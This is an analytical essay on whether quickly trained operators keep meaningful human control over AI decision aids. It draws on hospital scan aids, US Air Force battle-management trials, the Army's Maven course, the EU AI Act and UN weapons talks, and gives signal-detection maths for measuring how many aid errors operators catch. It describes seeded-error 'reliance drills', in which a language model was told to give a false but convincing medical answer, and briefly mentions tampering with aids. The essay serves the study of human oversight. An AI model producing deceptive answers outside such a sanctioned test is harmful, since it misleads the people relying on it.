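# What fast operator onboarding reveals and hides about meaningful human control

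## Meaningful human control and what it asks of an operator

A decision aid is software that recommends, ranks or warns, but leaves the decision to the operator, the person who uses the aid and can accept or reject its output. Hospitals use such aids to flag likely bleeding on brain scans, airlines to warn pilots that another aircraft is too close, and armed forces to propose which unit should respond to which threat. Many aids are easy to learn, and the US Air Force has said that battle managers in its own trials needed only minimal training. Fast onboarding, in which operators reach working proficiency in minutes, hours or a few days, saves money and lets people use the aid sooner.

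Suppose an emergency doctor spends a morning learning to use an aid that analyses CT scans of the head, highlights suspect regions and gives each scan a probability of haemorrhage. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of aid as a worked example. By evening she reads scans faster than before, and her reports are mostly right. She is proficient, meaning she can complete the normal task with the aid at the required speed and accuracy. What do we know at that point about her control over the aid?

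Suppose the aid is right on 95 of every 100 scans. A doctor who always agrees with it is also right on 95, without having judged any of the scans herself. Her catch rate, the share of the aid's wrong outputs that she rejects or corrects, is zero. A doctor who rejects everything catches every error but also discards all the good advice. An operator in control keeps the catch rate high and the false override rate, the share of correct outputs that the operator wrongly rejects, low. A good first day with the aid shows rather little about control, because it is compatible with almost any catch rate.

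### From a campaign phrase to a definition

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about weapons. Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, brought it into use in 2013 in a paper on UK policy towards fully autonomous weapons. Governments could already promise that a human would stay involved, and the word "meaningful" made that promise harder to keep with only token involvement. In a briefing the following year, the group argued that someone who presses a fire button because a computer indicates it, with no clear awareness of the situation, does not exercise substantive control. This is already a reason to doubt that quick proficiency shows meaningful control, because pressing a button at the right moment is easy to teach.

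The phrase "meaningful human control" won wide support before there was much agreement on what it meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define it with two conditions, tracking and tracing. They based these on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people control an action when it comes from a mechanism that responds to reasons and that they have made their own. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. Tracing requires that an outcome can be traced back to at least one person involved in the system's design or use who is in a position to understand what the system can do and to recognize that others may rightly hold them responsible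 for its effects.

The head-scan aid can illustrate both conditions. The hospital wants patients with bleeding to come first. Suppose the aid has learned from its training data that portable scanners, which staff wheel to the sickest patients, are associated with bleeding more often than fixed ones, so it ranks scans partly by scanner type. The ranking may look good for months, but it fails the tracking condition because the aid is responding to the type of scanner rather than to bleeding. When the hospital starts using portable scanners for routine cases, the ranking becomes unreliable. The aid also fails the tracing condition if nobody, from the developers to the doctor on shift, was in a position to understand that it worked this way.

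The two conditions have different consequences for training. Training operators will not make a badly built aid track the right reasons. Tracing does depend on what people know, but it requires at least one informed person, who could be an engineer or a head of department. So a doctor with three hours' instruction could belong to a system under meaningful human control, provided that someone else understands the aid and has arranged its use accordingly. This is a respectable defence of fast onboarding, and Gaube and colleagues lend it some support. They treat oversight as distributed across an organisation. A radiologist corrects single outputs, developers watch for a slow decline in the model over many cases, and a compliance officer can order retraining. A doctor who sees twenty scans a shift would be unlikely to spot a slow decline on her own.

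But the engineer is not in the room when the scan comes up. Chiou and Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, a paper for a NATO meeting, accept that tracking and tracing are important but object that they do not fully deal with what happens in the moment between a particular person and a particular system. In 2019, Michael Boardman and Fiona Butcher, of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, offered a definition that focuses more on the operator. They say people have meaningful control when they can make timely, informed choices that influence what the system does. One can test an individual operator for that, at least in principle. "Informed" should not mean "supplied with more information", though, because Chiou and Lee point out that too much information can tire people until they hand the work, and the feeling of responsibility, to the machine.

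Taken together, these accounts ask that a person can understand, judge and change what a system does, and can answer for it.

### Three things an operator has to notice

Operators cannot make an informed choice about a problem they have not noticed. Gaube and colleagues count detecting inaccurate outputs, recognising failures and spotting malicious manipulation among the parts of human oversight. For the operator of a decision aid, this means three detection tasks: noticing ordinary errors, noticing inputs the aid was not built for, and noticing that someone has tampered with it. Each task requires evidence the operator can see, the knowledge to interpret it, time, and the authority to refuse, but in quite different amounts.

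An ordinary error is a wrong output on the kind of case the developers had in mind, such as when the aid misses a thin bleed on a clear scan of an adult. To catch it, the doctor needs to see the scan itself, not just the aid's score. She also needs a minute or two to form her own view, and the authority to sign a report that contradicts the software. The knowledge she relies on is radiology, which she learned long before she used the aid. A short course on the aid may therefore be all the extra training an expert needs for this task, and here the defenders of fast onboarding have a good case. A novice who learns the job and the aid in the same week has no such knowledge to check the aid against.

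An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the data or conditions for which developers built and tested a model. Suppose the aid learned from adult scans and the next patient is four years old. Even a competent doctor with a sharp image can't tell from it what the aid learned from. Either someone has told her, or the aid has to signal that the case is unusual. Relying on that signal is risky. The EU data protection supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) lists as flawed the assumptions that systems will operate within predetermined conditions and that they will hand atypical cases over to people. The doctor also needs time to work through the case without the aid, and she may need the authority to set it aside for every child, a decision that often belongs to somebody else.

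Manipulation means changing the aid's inputs, outputs or explanations in order to mislead the aid or its user. An attacker might alter scan files on the hospital's network, or feed false radar tracks to an aid in a command post. The attacker tries to make the screen look normal, so the operator often needs evidence from another source, such as a second sensor, the original file or a call to the supposed sender of the data. She also needs some idea of how attacks work, which neither radiology training nor an ordinary software course will have given her. Checking another source takes longer than looking at the screen again. The right response may be to stop using the aid and raise an alarm, which a junior operator may not have the authority to do.

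Authority is easy to overlook because an operator with an override button appears to have it. Gaube and colleagues say that to intervene, a person must be able to recognise when action is necessary and have the control to carry it out. They warn that oversight which gives people responsibility without the agency to prevent harm creates an illusion of control. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls an operator in that position a "moral crumple zone" because, like the front of a car in a crash, the person takes the damage and protects the system. The EU's data protection supervisor defines an operator as someone with proper training and enough authority to override the system's decisions. Some of the people whom organisations call operators do not meet that definition.

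Operators who have evidence, knowledge, time and authority do not always use them, and researchers have named several ways this happens. Automation bias is following an aid's output instead of checking other available evidence. Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants. The two overlap, but a pilot can be complacent about a system that has offered no advice. Alert fatigue is responding less to warnings after many false or unimportant ones. It takes time to build up, so a trial on the first day is unlikely to detect it.

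Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts an aid and how reliable it is in the case at hand, which matters more than its average reliability. If a doctor trusts the aid because it is right 95 times in 100, that trust may be well calibrated for adults but badly calibrated for a four-year-old.

### What the rules ask for

Existing rules require capable operators but don't specify how to measure that capability. The main US text for weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 (January 2023 version), requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, and their training must let them understand what the system's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions. The directive sets no required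 number of training hours or minimum catch rate. Because it governs weapon systems, it would mostly not cover software that only helps a staff officer plan.

The EU's AI Act, which excludes purely military uses, is more specific about the person overseeing the system. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the system's capacities and limits, detect anomalies and unexpected performance, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard, override or stop the system. This is close to a list of the detection tasks, although the article does not specifically name manipulation as something the overseer should detect. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

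Under the Act's original timetable, most of these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. When a hospital must comply therefore depends on the outcome of that proposal and on which category its aid falls into.

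The United Nations talks concern weapons that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. A targeting aid that can only recommend is outside their scope, even if the person approving its recommendations gives them little attention. Still, diplomats in Geneva have argued for years over what the people behind an autonomous weapon should understand, and the drafts show how that demand shrank. At the end of 2025, the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) was working from its *Rolling text* (2025), under which states should ensure that people understand a system's capabilities and limitations, through realistic testing and training for operators and their chain of command. The text also called for understandable interfaces and measures against automation bias.

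In the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduces a revision on 3 September 2026. With one small amendment, the text would ensure only that the system can be understood, because, he explains, "an understanding is difficult to ensure". This matters for fast onboarding because a soldier one day into the job may understand very little of a weapon that is entirely understandable.

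The group adopted its report by consensus the next day. The chair told a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* that the report keeps a requirement of control and human judgement. But Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) says it drops the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and blames states including Russia and the United States for weakening the text. Only weeks earlier, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had said in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that testing, and adequately predictable and reliable functions, are essential to making human control meaningful.

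Some governments also read the surviving phrase, "control and human judgment", narrowly. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said at the group's closing session that the phrase sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Russia told the preparatory meeting that states should decide the forms and methods of control for themselves.

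The review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (JURIST, 2026) reports that the convention works by consensus, so opposition from the United States and Russia, among others, was enough to block the mandate. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how, during the last night, "negotiate" became "elaborate" and a mention of prohibitions and restrictions was dropped. The ICRC (2026) regretted the outcome, while the conference's Swiss president defended it as a significant step forward. The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will decide whether it is legally binding only after the drafting is done.

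## What military trials of quickly trained operators measured

The US Air Force's remark about minimal training comes from a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each experiment, software companies and a military coding team get about two weeks in Las Vegas to build decision aids. Battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an air battle, then try the aids in a simulated conflict. The Air Force ran three of these sprints in 2025 and at least two related events in 2026.

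The sprints use a model that divides command into 52 decisions, 13 of them in battle management. DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* explains that each decision informs the next. A battle manager works out which actions are possible against an object of interest, then which weapon system suits the job, then what else the mission needs, such as refuelling or jamming. Each 2025 sprint focused on one of these decisions. Colonel Jonathan Zall, who developed the model, told DefenseScoop that "we're not professional scientists" but that his team was trying to use the scientific method.

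### Three sprints in 2025

In April 2025, US and Canadian battle managers worked through a combat scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with the new aids. Henley (2025) reports the results in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. Henley works in Air Force public affairs, so these are the service's own claims. Average decision time fell seven-fold. The aids responded to more than twice as many "dilemmas" as people alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with machine errors "on par with human error". The tools "required minimal training", but Henley doesn't say how long the training took or what it covered.

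The operators presumably needed little training because, like the doctor with the scan-reading aid, they already knew the job. If the aids gave three times as many valid solutions at the same error rate, they also gave about three times as many invalid ones, and someone has to separate the two. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* repeats the claim about errors but, like Henley, gives no figure for the error rate.

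The second sprint, in the summer of 2025, covered choosing a weapon for a target. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), two companies' aids each produced more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in one hour and were again about as accurate as people. In one case, changing a single algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

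Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team behind the sprints, was more measured when he talked to reporters that September. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he says an aid wrote 10 plans in roughly eight seconds, while the staff took 16 minutes to write three. But some of the aid's plans were not viable. He gave the example of an aid that proposed an infrared-guided weapon when the sky was cloudy. Such a weapon homes in on heat, which cloud can block.

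That plan might look fine on a screen, since the target, the aircraft and the weapon all exist and could all be in range. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) points out that subtle errors like this are harder to catch than blatant ones and take more expertise to correct. An experienced battle manager has that expertise, though she would still have to remember to ask about the weather. A novice probably doesn't have it. Somebody caught the cloud error, since Claude could describe it, but it is unclear from the public accounts whether an operator caught it during the run or an assessor caught it afterwards.

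The eight seconds include only the time the software took to write ten plans, not the time a person needs to read them. The seven-fold gain in the first sprint was for people and software together, so it is more useful for estimating how fast a unit would decide.

The third sprint, in September 2025, required whole plans. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the best aid's plans were viable and tactically valid. Operators without an aid took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their options met that standard.

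Colonel John Ohlund, who by then directed the team, gave most of the caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The planners had one hour for problems outside their normal training, and the organisers deliberately put them under pressure. They had about 20 pages of documents to read beforehand, including spreadsheets of weapons data, and often forgot or misremembered what they had read. The data were unclassified stand-ins for the figures they used at work. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company with the 97% aid had cleaned up all the data and put the written guidance into a form its software could use. Comparing the 48% with the 97% therefore means comparing people working on unfamiliar problems under stress with the best of several aids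 working on cleaned-up data. Neither account gives figures for the other aids.

The third sprint's simulation mostly left out weather, which had caused trouble in the summer. People added it by hand, announcing effects such as a closed airfield or a delay, a method known as white carding. So the 97% is weak evidence about whether the aids had stopped recommending infrared weapons in cloud.

Ohlund's team also observed no hallucinations. Henley defines these as incorrect or irrelevant outputs, but some of the best aid's remaining 3% would seem to fit that definition, so the team probably meant something narrower, such as invented facts. Henley also says the organisers monitored the outputs. Spotting bad plans is much easier for an organiser watching for them than for an operator trying to finish a task.

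The operators' trust in the aids rose during the sprint. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen arrived sceptical, found some of the outputs to be "about 80% solutions", and came to see them as a good foundation to build on. It is sensible to treat an aid's output as a draft that still needs work. But Henley presents the general rise in trust as progress in itself, without comparing it with how often each aid was right. The weaker aids deserved less trust than the best one, and the published accounts don't show whether the operators could tell them apart.

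### Two trials in 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force linked the three decisions in a larger event, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or MASH. Each run used three aids from different teams. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) describes how software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data from one aid to the next. The operators saw a single interface, whichever company's aid was running behind it. This makes onboarding quicker because operators only have to learn one screen. But if the screen doesn't show which aid is running, they may find it harder to remember that one company's aid is weak on, say, jamming.

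Linking the aids also makes errors harder to trace, because an operator who looks only at the finished plan has to notice a mistake that may have entered two steps earlier. Errors can accumulate across the three steps as well. If each aid gives a valid output 97% of the time and their errors are independent, all three steps will be valid in about 91% of cases. If each aid is valid 70% of the time, all three will be valid in only 34%. These numbers are only an illustration, since the public accounts of MASH give no error rates and a later aid or an alert operator might repair an earlier mistake.

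MASH provides some evidence that operators noticed flaws. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) describes them as "expert evaluators" whose task was to stress-test the aids' logic and find its limits, with the developers sitting directly behind them. Elizabeth Frost, who led the event for the laboratory, saw a marked rise in the number and quality of plans in the second week, after the developers had acted on the feedback. Operators may look less hard for flaws in a real operation, where their assignment is to get the strike or the rescue under way rather than to test the aids.

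Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said that one tasking had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that with the tool they finished five or six. By then, though, the team also had a week's practice. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the data was still being analyzed, but that early trends showed much faster decisions.

The next DASH followed in July 2026, with a Space Force officer leading a mixed crew. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, describes scenarios in which the rules of engagement changed partway through. This is a useful addition because an aid that keeps working from the old rules will produce plans that look competent but are no longer allowed. Laboratory software compared the runs with and without aids in real time, and showed operators and companies how the process had gone. Frost concluded that a well-designed team of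 people and machines can free up an operator's attention. Henley does not report whether the operators used any of that attention to check the aids, and gives no error figures.

Ohlund wants future trials to use ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems would be more realistic, but they would make a catch rate harder to measure, because assessors have to agree on which recommendations are wrong before they can count how many an operator caught.

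### The Army's short course on Maven

The Army, meanwhile, is preparing soldiers to use the Maven Smart System, a decision aid, in real operations. The system gathers battlefield data, including imagery and video, and uses AI to detect, track and flag targets. *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* (Stenson, 2026) reported in March that senior instructors were developing a standardised, hands-on, eight-hour course for the soldiers who operate it. Mike Clowser, who led the training plan, explained the hurry by saying that "Maven's use is being fielded so fast". In August, AFCEA's *Army Progressing on AI Systems for Modernization* (2026) quoted another Army official, Paul Reese, on the rush to build classes before soldiers receive their new command systems.

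By June the basic course was down to six hours. The Mission Command Center of Excellence's *MCCoE Maven Smart System training prepares 166th RSG for upcoming missions* (2026) also lists a two-hour overview for senior leaders and a 40-hour course for soldiers who build applications on the system. That month, instructors taught the operator and builder courses to 12 soldiers in a support unit in Puerto Rico, days before an exercise. The operator course focused on mapping and layering data. Clowser's short description of the course doesn't mention how to recognise a wrongly flagged target, although the instructors may well cover that in class.

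Six hours of training may be plenty for a soldier who uses Maven to keep a map of supply routes up to date. It looks short for one who has to judge whether a vehicle the software flagged is really a missile launcher. The second soldier would need knowledge from earlier training, but the published curriculum sorts people by their role with the software, not by what they already know.

### What the trials leave unmeasured

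The Las Vegas trials are good evidence that trained battle managers can learn a new aid within days and get more done with it. The seven-fold gain is probably too large to come from practice alone. The trials also show that operators and developers can find and fix flaws quickly when they work side by side.

Practice must account for some of the difference, however. In the first sprint, the operators ran the baseline first, so they had already been through one scenario of the same type when they got the aids. Researchers usually deal with this by having half the crews start with the aid and half without it, but the public accounts don't mention any such arrangement.

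The presence of the developers matters more for the question of control. An operator who has spent two weeks reporting faults to the programmers knows the software's weak points unusually well, and can ask them about an output that looks odd. A battle manager who first uses the finished product after a short course has neither advantage. So even if the Air Force did publish the rate at which operators caught errors in these trials, it would probably be higher than the rate in ordinary use.

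The Air Force hasn't published a catch rate, the share of the software's errors that operators catch. The call for proposals for the second sprint, posted on BidNet Direct, says the trial was meant to measure how many decision opportunities the team of people and software recognises or misses, how fast and accurate its decisions are, and how confident the operator is in its solutions. Accuracy is the closest of these to a catch rate, but it is measured for the operator and software together. Suppose one aid is right 90 times in 100 and its operator catches no errors. Another is right 80 times in 100, and its operator catches and corrects half of the 20 errors. Both teams score 90%, though only the second operator has contributed any judgement.

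The data to separate the two may well exist. The 711th Human Performance Wing, the part of the Air Force Research Laboratory that studies how people work with machines, collected data on operators' performance, workload and teamwork in the second sprint. Assessors had to decide which plans were valid in order to report a percentage. If the wing also recorded which plans the operators accepted, it could compare the two lists to calculate a catch rate and a false override rate.

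The wing does not appear to have published a technical report on any of the sprints. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Fight's On!* (2025), a magazine about its work, mentions that a contractor's evaluation platform has assessed AI tools for air battle management but gives no results. Researchers connected with the wing know how to measure people's responses to an aid's recommendations. Beth Hartzler, who works with one of its branches, took part in a 2023 study that varied the quality of the recommendations and recorded whether people complied with, verified or rejected them.

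A catch rate matters more as the number of outputs grows. One aid produced 6,000 solutions in an hour. If 97% were valid, 180 would be invalid, and if only 70% were valid, 1,800 would be. A person who spent ten seconds on each solution would need almost 17 hours to review them all.

A battle manager wouldn't have to read all 6,000 plans. There were about 300 for each problem, and she needs only one good plan per problem, so she would probably look at the few that the aid ranks highest. But a single flaw in the aid can affect all of those plans. If it ignores cloud, its top ten plans on a cloudy day may all rely on infrared weapons, and comparing them with one another won't help her notice the error.

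Ohlund expects operators to depend more on the ranking as the aids improve. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, he describes a future in which the computer makes and ranks all the recommendations and the person makes "some final decisions". That person can reject a bad plan, but she may never learn that the aid ranked a better one too low for her to see.

### The case for fast onboarding

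Defenders of the trials can reply that this asks too much of a two-week sprint. The Air Force wanted to learn whether companies could build useful aids quickly, and what to ask for when it buys them. Putting developers next to operators is the right design for that purpose, and nobody was certifying the aids. Claude told reporters that two weeks was too short to build in all the checks and balances, and that a system for real use would take longer. Ohlund said none of the aids in the third sprint was ready for operational use. Both men also expect a person to keep the final decision.

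There are also reasons to give users these aids early. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends putting such tools into command centres during real operations, partly because this builds a community of experienced users who can tell engineers what needs fixing. On a podcast from War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, two officers say the headquarters of the Army's I Corps adopted Maven in six weeks. They credit it with halving the time staff spent on processing, which left officers more time to think. Long training also has a drawback if staff keep working slowly by hand in the meantime.

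Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's battle network programmes, argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* for starting with narrow uses, where operators can check results because they still have a good intuition of what those results should look like. This seems right for a task like matching a familiar weapon to a familiar target, but it works less well for the plans in the later trials, which combined air, space, cyber and naval forces. Ohlund expects air battle managers to prepare space and cyber options that they have no authority to carry out, so that a general can choose among them. A battle manager's intuition about a cyber operation may not be very good, and the general may assume that she has checked the option.

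The defenders' best argument is that an aid can improve results even if operators catch few of its errors. Suppose a staff has 20 problems to solve and picks a plan for each at random from its own options, of which 48% are valid. It can expect about ten bad plans. If it instead accepts all of the best aid's suggestions without checking them, and so catches none of the errors, it can expect fewer than one. With an aid that is right only 70% of the time, it can expect six.

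How far the argument applies depends on how well the staff plan without the aid. Real planners don't choose at random, and the 48% comes from a scenario that the organisers designed to be hard. If staff get 90% of routine plans right on their own and the aid is right 70% of the time, they would have to catch about three-quarters of its errors just to do as well as before. Even that assumes they never reject a good plan and always return to their own methods when they catch a bad one. In that case, nobody could tell whether the aid helps without knowing what share of its errors the staff catch.

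The low human score also matters for checking, because people who write valid plans less than half the time on unfamiliar problems may not be good at spotting a machine's invalid ones. This isn't certain, since checking a plan is often easier than writing one, but time pressure makes checking harder. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that these systems produce recommendations so fast that independent verification is difficult.

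A commander could reasonably accept an aid because it gets good results. But if the results are good because the software is good, and the operator approves whatever it proposes, then the people who built and tested the software, not the operator, are keeping bad plans out. According to Claude, those people had not yet had time to do that for the prototypes in the second sprint.

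## Why a short proficiency test says little about catching errors

An organisation that wants to know whether its operators add any judgement of their own might test them at the end of the course. It could give each person 50 ordinary cases and pass everyone who reaches the required speed and accuracy. This is a reasonable test of proficiency but a very weak test of whether operators catch the aid's errors, because a good aid makes so few that 50 cases may contain one or two, or none.

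### Accepting and rejecting as signal detection

Signal detection theory is a standard way to analyse tasks in which someone has to pick out a signal from a background that resembles it. The signal is a weapon in a suitcase for a baggage screener, and a wrong output for the operator of a decision aid, who reports it by rejecting the output. Each decision has one of four outcomes.

| | The aid is wrong | The aid is right |
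|---|---|---|
| **The operator rejects** | Hit (a caught error) | False alarm (a false override) |
| **The operator accepts** | Miss | Correct acceptance |

In these terms, the catch rate is the hit rate and the false override rate is the false alarm rate. An operator can raise both just by rejecting more of everything.

The theory deals with this by separating two quantities. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is how well the operator can tell wrong outputs from right ones. The response criterion is how much evidence of a fault she needs before she rejects. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, treat the two as theoretically independent, so that either can change while the other stays the same. To calculate them, one converts each rate to a z-score, its position on a bell curve measured in standard deviations from the middle:

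d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false override rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false override rate)]

A catch rate of 80% with a false override rate of 2% gives a d′ of about 2.9, which is good discrimination. The criterion is about 0.6, and its positive sign means the operator leans towards accepting.

A radiologist who has stopped looking at the scans may still have the high sensitivity needed to spot errors, but her criterion is so far towards acceptance that she never does. A novice who has just heard that the aid makes mistakes may reject many outputs without being good at picking the wrong ones. A short course can probably shift the criterion, since a warning alone may make people reject more. Sensitivity depends on knowing the job and having evidence to look at, and a morning's software training adds little to either.

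### What overall accuracy hides

Suppose the aid is right in a share p of cases, and the operator has catch rate c and false override rate f. The accuracy of the two together is:

joint accuracy = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)c

The first term covers the right outputs that the operator leaves alone, and the second covers the wrong ones she catches. The formula holds only if the final answer is wrong whenever she overrides a right output and right whenever she catches a wrong one. Both conditions are always met when there are only two possible answers, such as bleeding or no bleeding.

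In the Air Force's third sprint, 97% of the best aid's plans were valid (p = 0.97). An operator who accepted everything from that aid would score 97.0%. One who caught 80% of the errors and wrongly overrode 2% of the correct outputs would score 97.46%. Over 10,000 decisions, the second operator would correct 240 of the aid's 300 errors and spoil 194 of its 9,700 correct outputs, for a net gain of 46. If her false override rate were 2.5%, the gain would disappear, and she would score almost the same as an operator who accepted every output without checking it.

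Telling these two operators apart by overall accuracy takes about 20,000 decisions from each. With that many, the test has an 80% chance of detecting the difference (its power) and a 5% risk of finding one where none exists (its significance level). A doctor who reads twenty scans a shift would need 1,000 shifts to make that many decisions.

Error-catching is harder to test with battle plans, because a plan can be wrong in many ways. An operator who rejects a bad plan may write another bad one, and one who rejects a good plan may replace it with another good one. If the careful operator's replacements are valid half the time in both situations, her score falls to 97.23%, and the assessor needs more than 80,000 decisions from each person.

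Scoring operators on overall accuracy can also reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose the careful operator keeps the same sensitivity but becomes more willing to accept outputs. On the standard bell-curve model, her overall accuracy peaks at about 98.4%, when she catches only 60% of the errors and overrides 0.4% of the correct outputs. Her score is higher than before, but she misses twice as many errors. That may be fine if all mistakes are equally harmful. But if letting an error through is ten times as harmful as a needless override, she should catch about 85% of the errors, even though she would then override about 3% of the correct outputs. Her overall accuracy would be 96.5%, which is lower than if she approved everything.

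An assessor could identify an operator who never overrides anything from the software's log, without any statistics. The log would be less useful for telling the other operators apart, because the careful operator overrides about 4% of outputs, and so does someone who rejects one output in 25 at random. To tell whether the overrides were justified, the assessor has to know which outputs were wrong.

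Even an assessor who does know will learn little from a short session. If the aid is right 97% of the time, a 50-case session has a 22% chance of containing no errors and a 34% chance of containing exactly one. An operator who catches only half of all errors would miss none in 47% of such sessions, and one who catches 80% would miss none in 74%. A session with no missed errors is therefore rather weak evidence for telling a good checker from a mediocre one.

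Estimating a catch rate near 80% to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 62 errors. An aid that is right 70% of the time makes that many in about 200 ordinary cases, one that is right 97% of the time in about 2,100, and one that is right 99.5% of the time in over 12,000. So as developers improve an aid, it gets harder to find out whether operators are checking it.

### Seeding errors on purpose

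An assessor who can't wait for 62 errors to occur can use seeded errors, which are known wrong outputs placed in a test or in live work to see whether the operator catches them. A test with 62 seeded errors among 124 cases would fit into a day or two. Seeding also saves a lot of work afterwards, because the assessor already knows which outputs are wrong and doesn't need a panel of experts to review 2,100 cases.

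Estimating a false override rate near 2% to within one percentage point still takes about 750 correct outputs, and a test with 62 would produce only one or two false overrides. Ordinary work can supply the rest of the correct outputs, if someone later checks whether the outputs the operator rejected were wrong.

Airports have used seeding for years. Many use a system called Threat Image Projection, which inserts pre-recorded X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs into the images of passengers' luggage while screeners are at work. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), at many airports, under EU rules, a screener whose hit rate falls below a minimum must take remedial training and pass a test of image interpretation before returning to work. The projected images also give screeners regular practice and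 feedback, which they would otherwise hardly get because real bombs are rare.

At the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners caught 88% of the projected threats. How well that figure predicts their detection of real threats depends on how realistic the projected ones look. The researchers asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 of the images, and after a correction for how they had picked the sample, 34% seemed to contain a visual flaw or an implausible scene. In some, the threat appeared to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, a gun lay on top of a small purse, an implausible place to hide it. These problems were much more common in images of loose items in a tray (65%) than in images of bags (8%). A screener who learns to spot the flaws could score well without getting any better at finding weapons.

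Errors planted in a decision aid's output to test operators need the same care. A good model would be the infrared-guided weapon that an Air Force aid proposed under a cloudy sky, because catching that error requires checking the weapon against the weather. A plan that sends a tanker aircraft to bomb a runway is so obviously wrong that it would mostly test whether the operator is paying attention.

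Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose extending the idea to people who use AI. In a reliance drill, an organisation secretly impairs the AI's advice and watches whether the user notices. The closest existing practice is companies sending fake scam emails to their own staff. The organisation decides how to impair the AI, assesses the risk, runs the drill, checks for harm, and then corrects any over-reliance it finds. Corrections range from a simple warning to removing the AI from the workplace.

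The errors can be easy to produce. Hunter and colleagues instructed a language model, GPT-4o mini, to give a false but convincing answer to a medical exam question about a patient's heart sounds. It named the wrong heart condition and invented a plausible reason. Without the instruction, it usually answered correctly.

For doctors who use AI to draft replies to patients, Hunter and colleagues suggest seeding an error in perhaps one email in every thousand and blocking any faulty email from being sent. That rate is sensible for keeping doctors alert without getting in their way, but it is too low to measure how well an individual doctor catches errors. A doctor would have to handle 62,000 emails to see 62 seeded errors. Hunter and colleagues also treat a user who misses a seeded error as potentially over-reliant, which is harsh when the user has seen so few. With a single seeded error, a doctor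 who catches 80% of mistakes would fail one time in five, and a doctor who catches 40% would pass two times in five.

The drills are still a proposal, and Hunter and colleagues have no results yet. They outline a trial with about 150 medical students, in which one group would answer questions unaided, another would have AI advice, and a third would have the same advice plus one or two drills with feedback.

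### People miss more when errors are rare

A test packed with errors can overstate how many errors an operator will catch at work. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* gives their main result, which is that the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. If the same held for decision aids, an operator could catch 93% of the errors in a test where half the outputs were wrong, but only 70% at work with an aid that was wrong 1% of the time.

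Researchers call this the prevalence effect, or low-prevalence effect, and have since found it in searches for letters, road hazards, skin lesions and signs of cancer on mammograms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that found it even in experts such as trained radiologists and US airport screeners. Most of this work involves image searches, though, so we can't assume the exact numbers apply to a staff officer checking a written plan.

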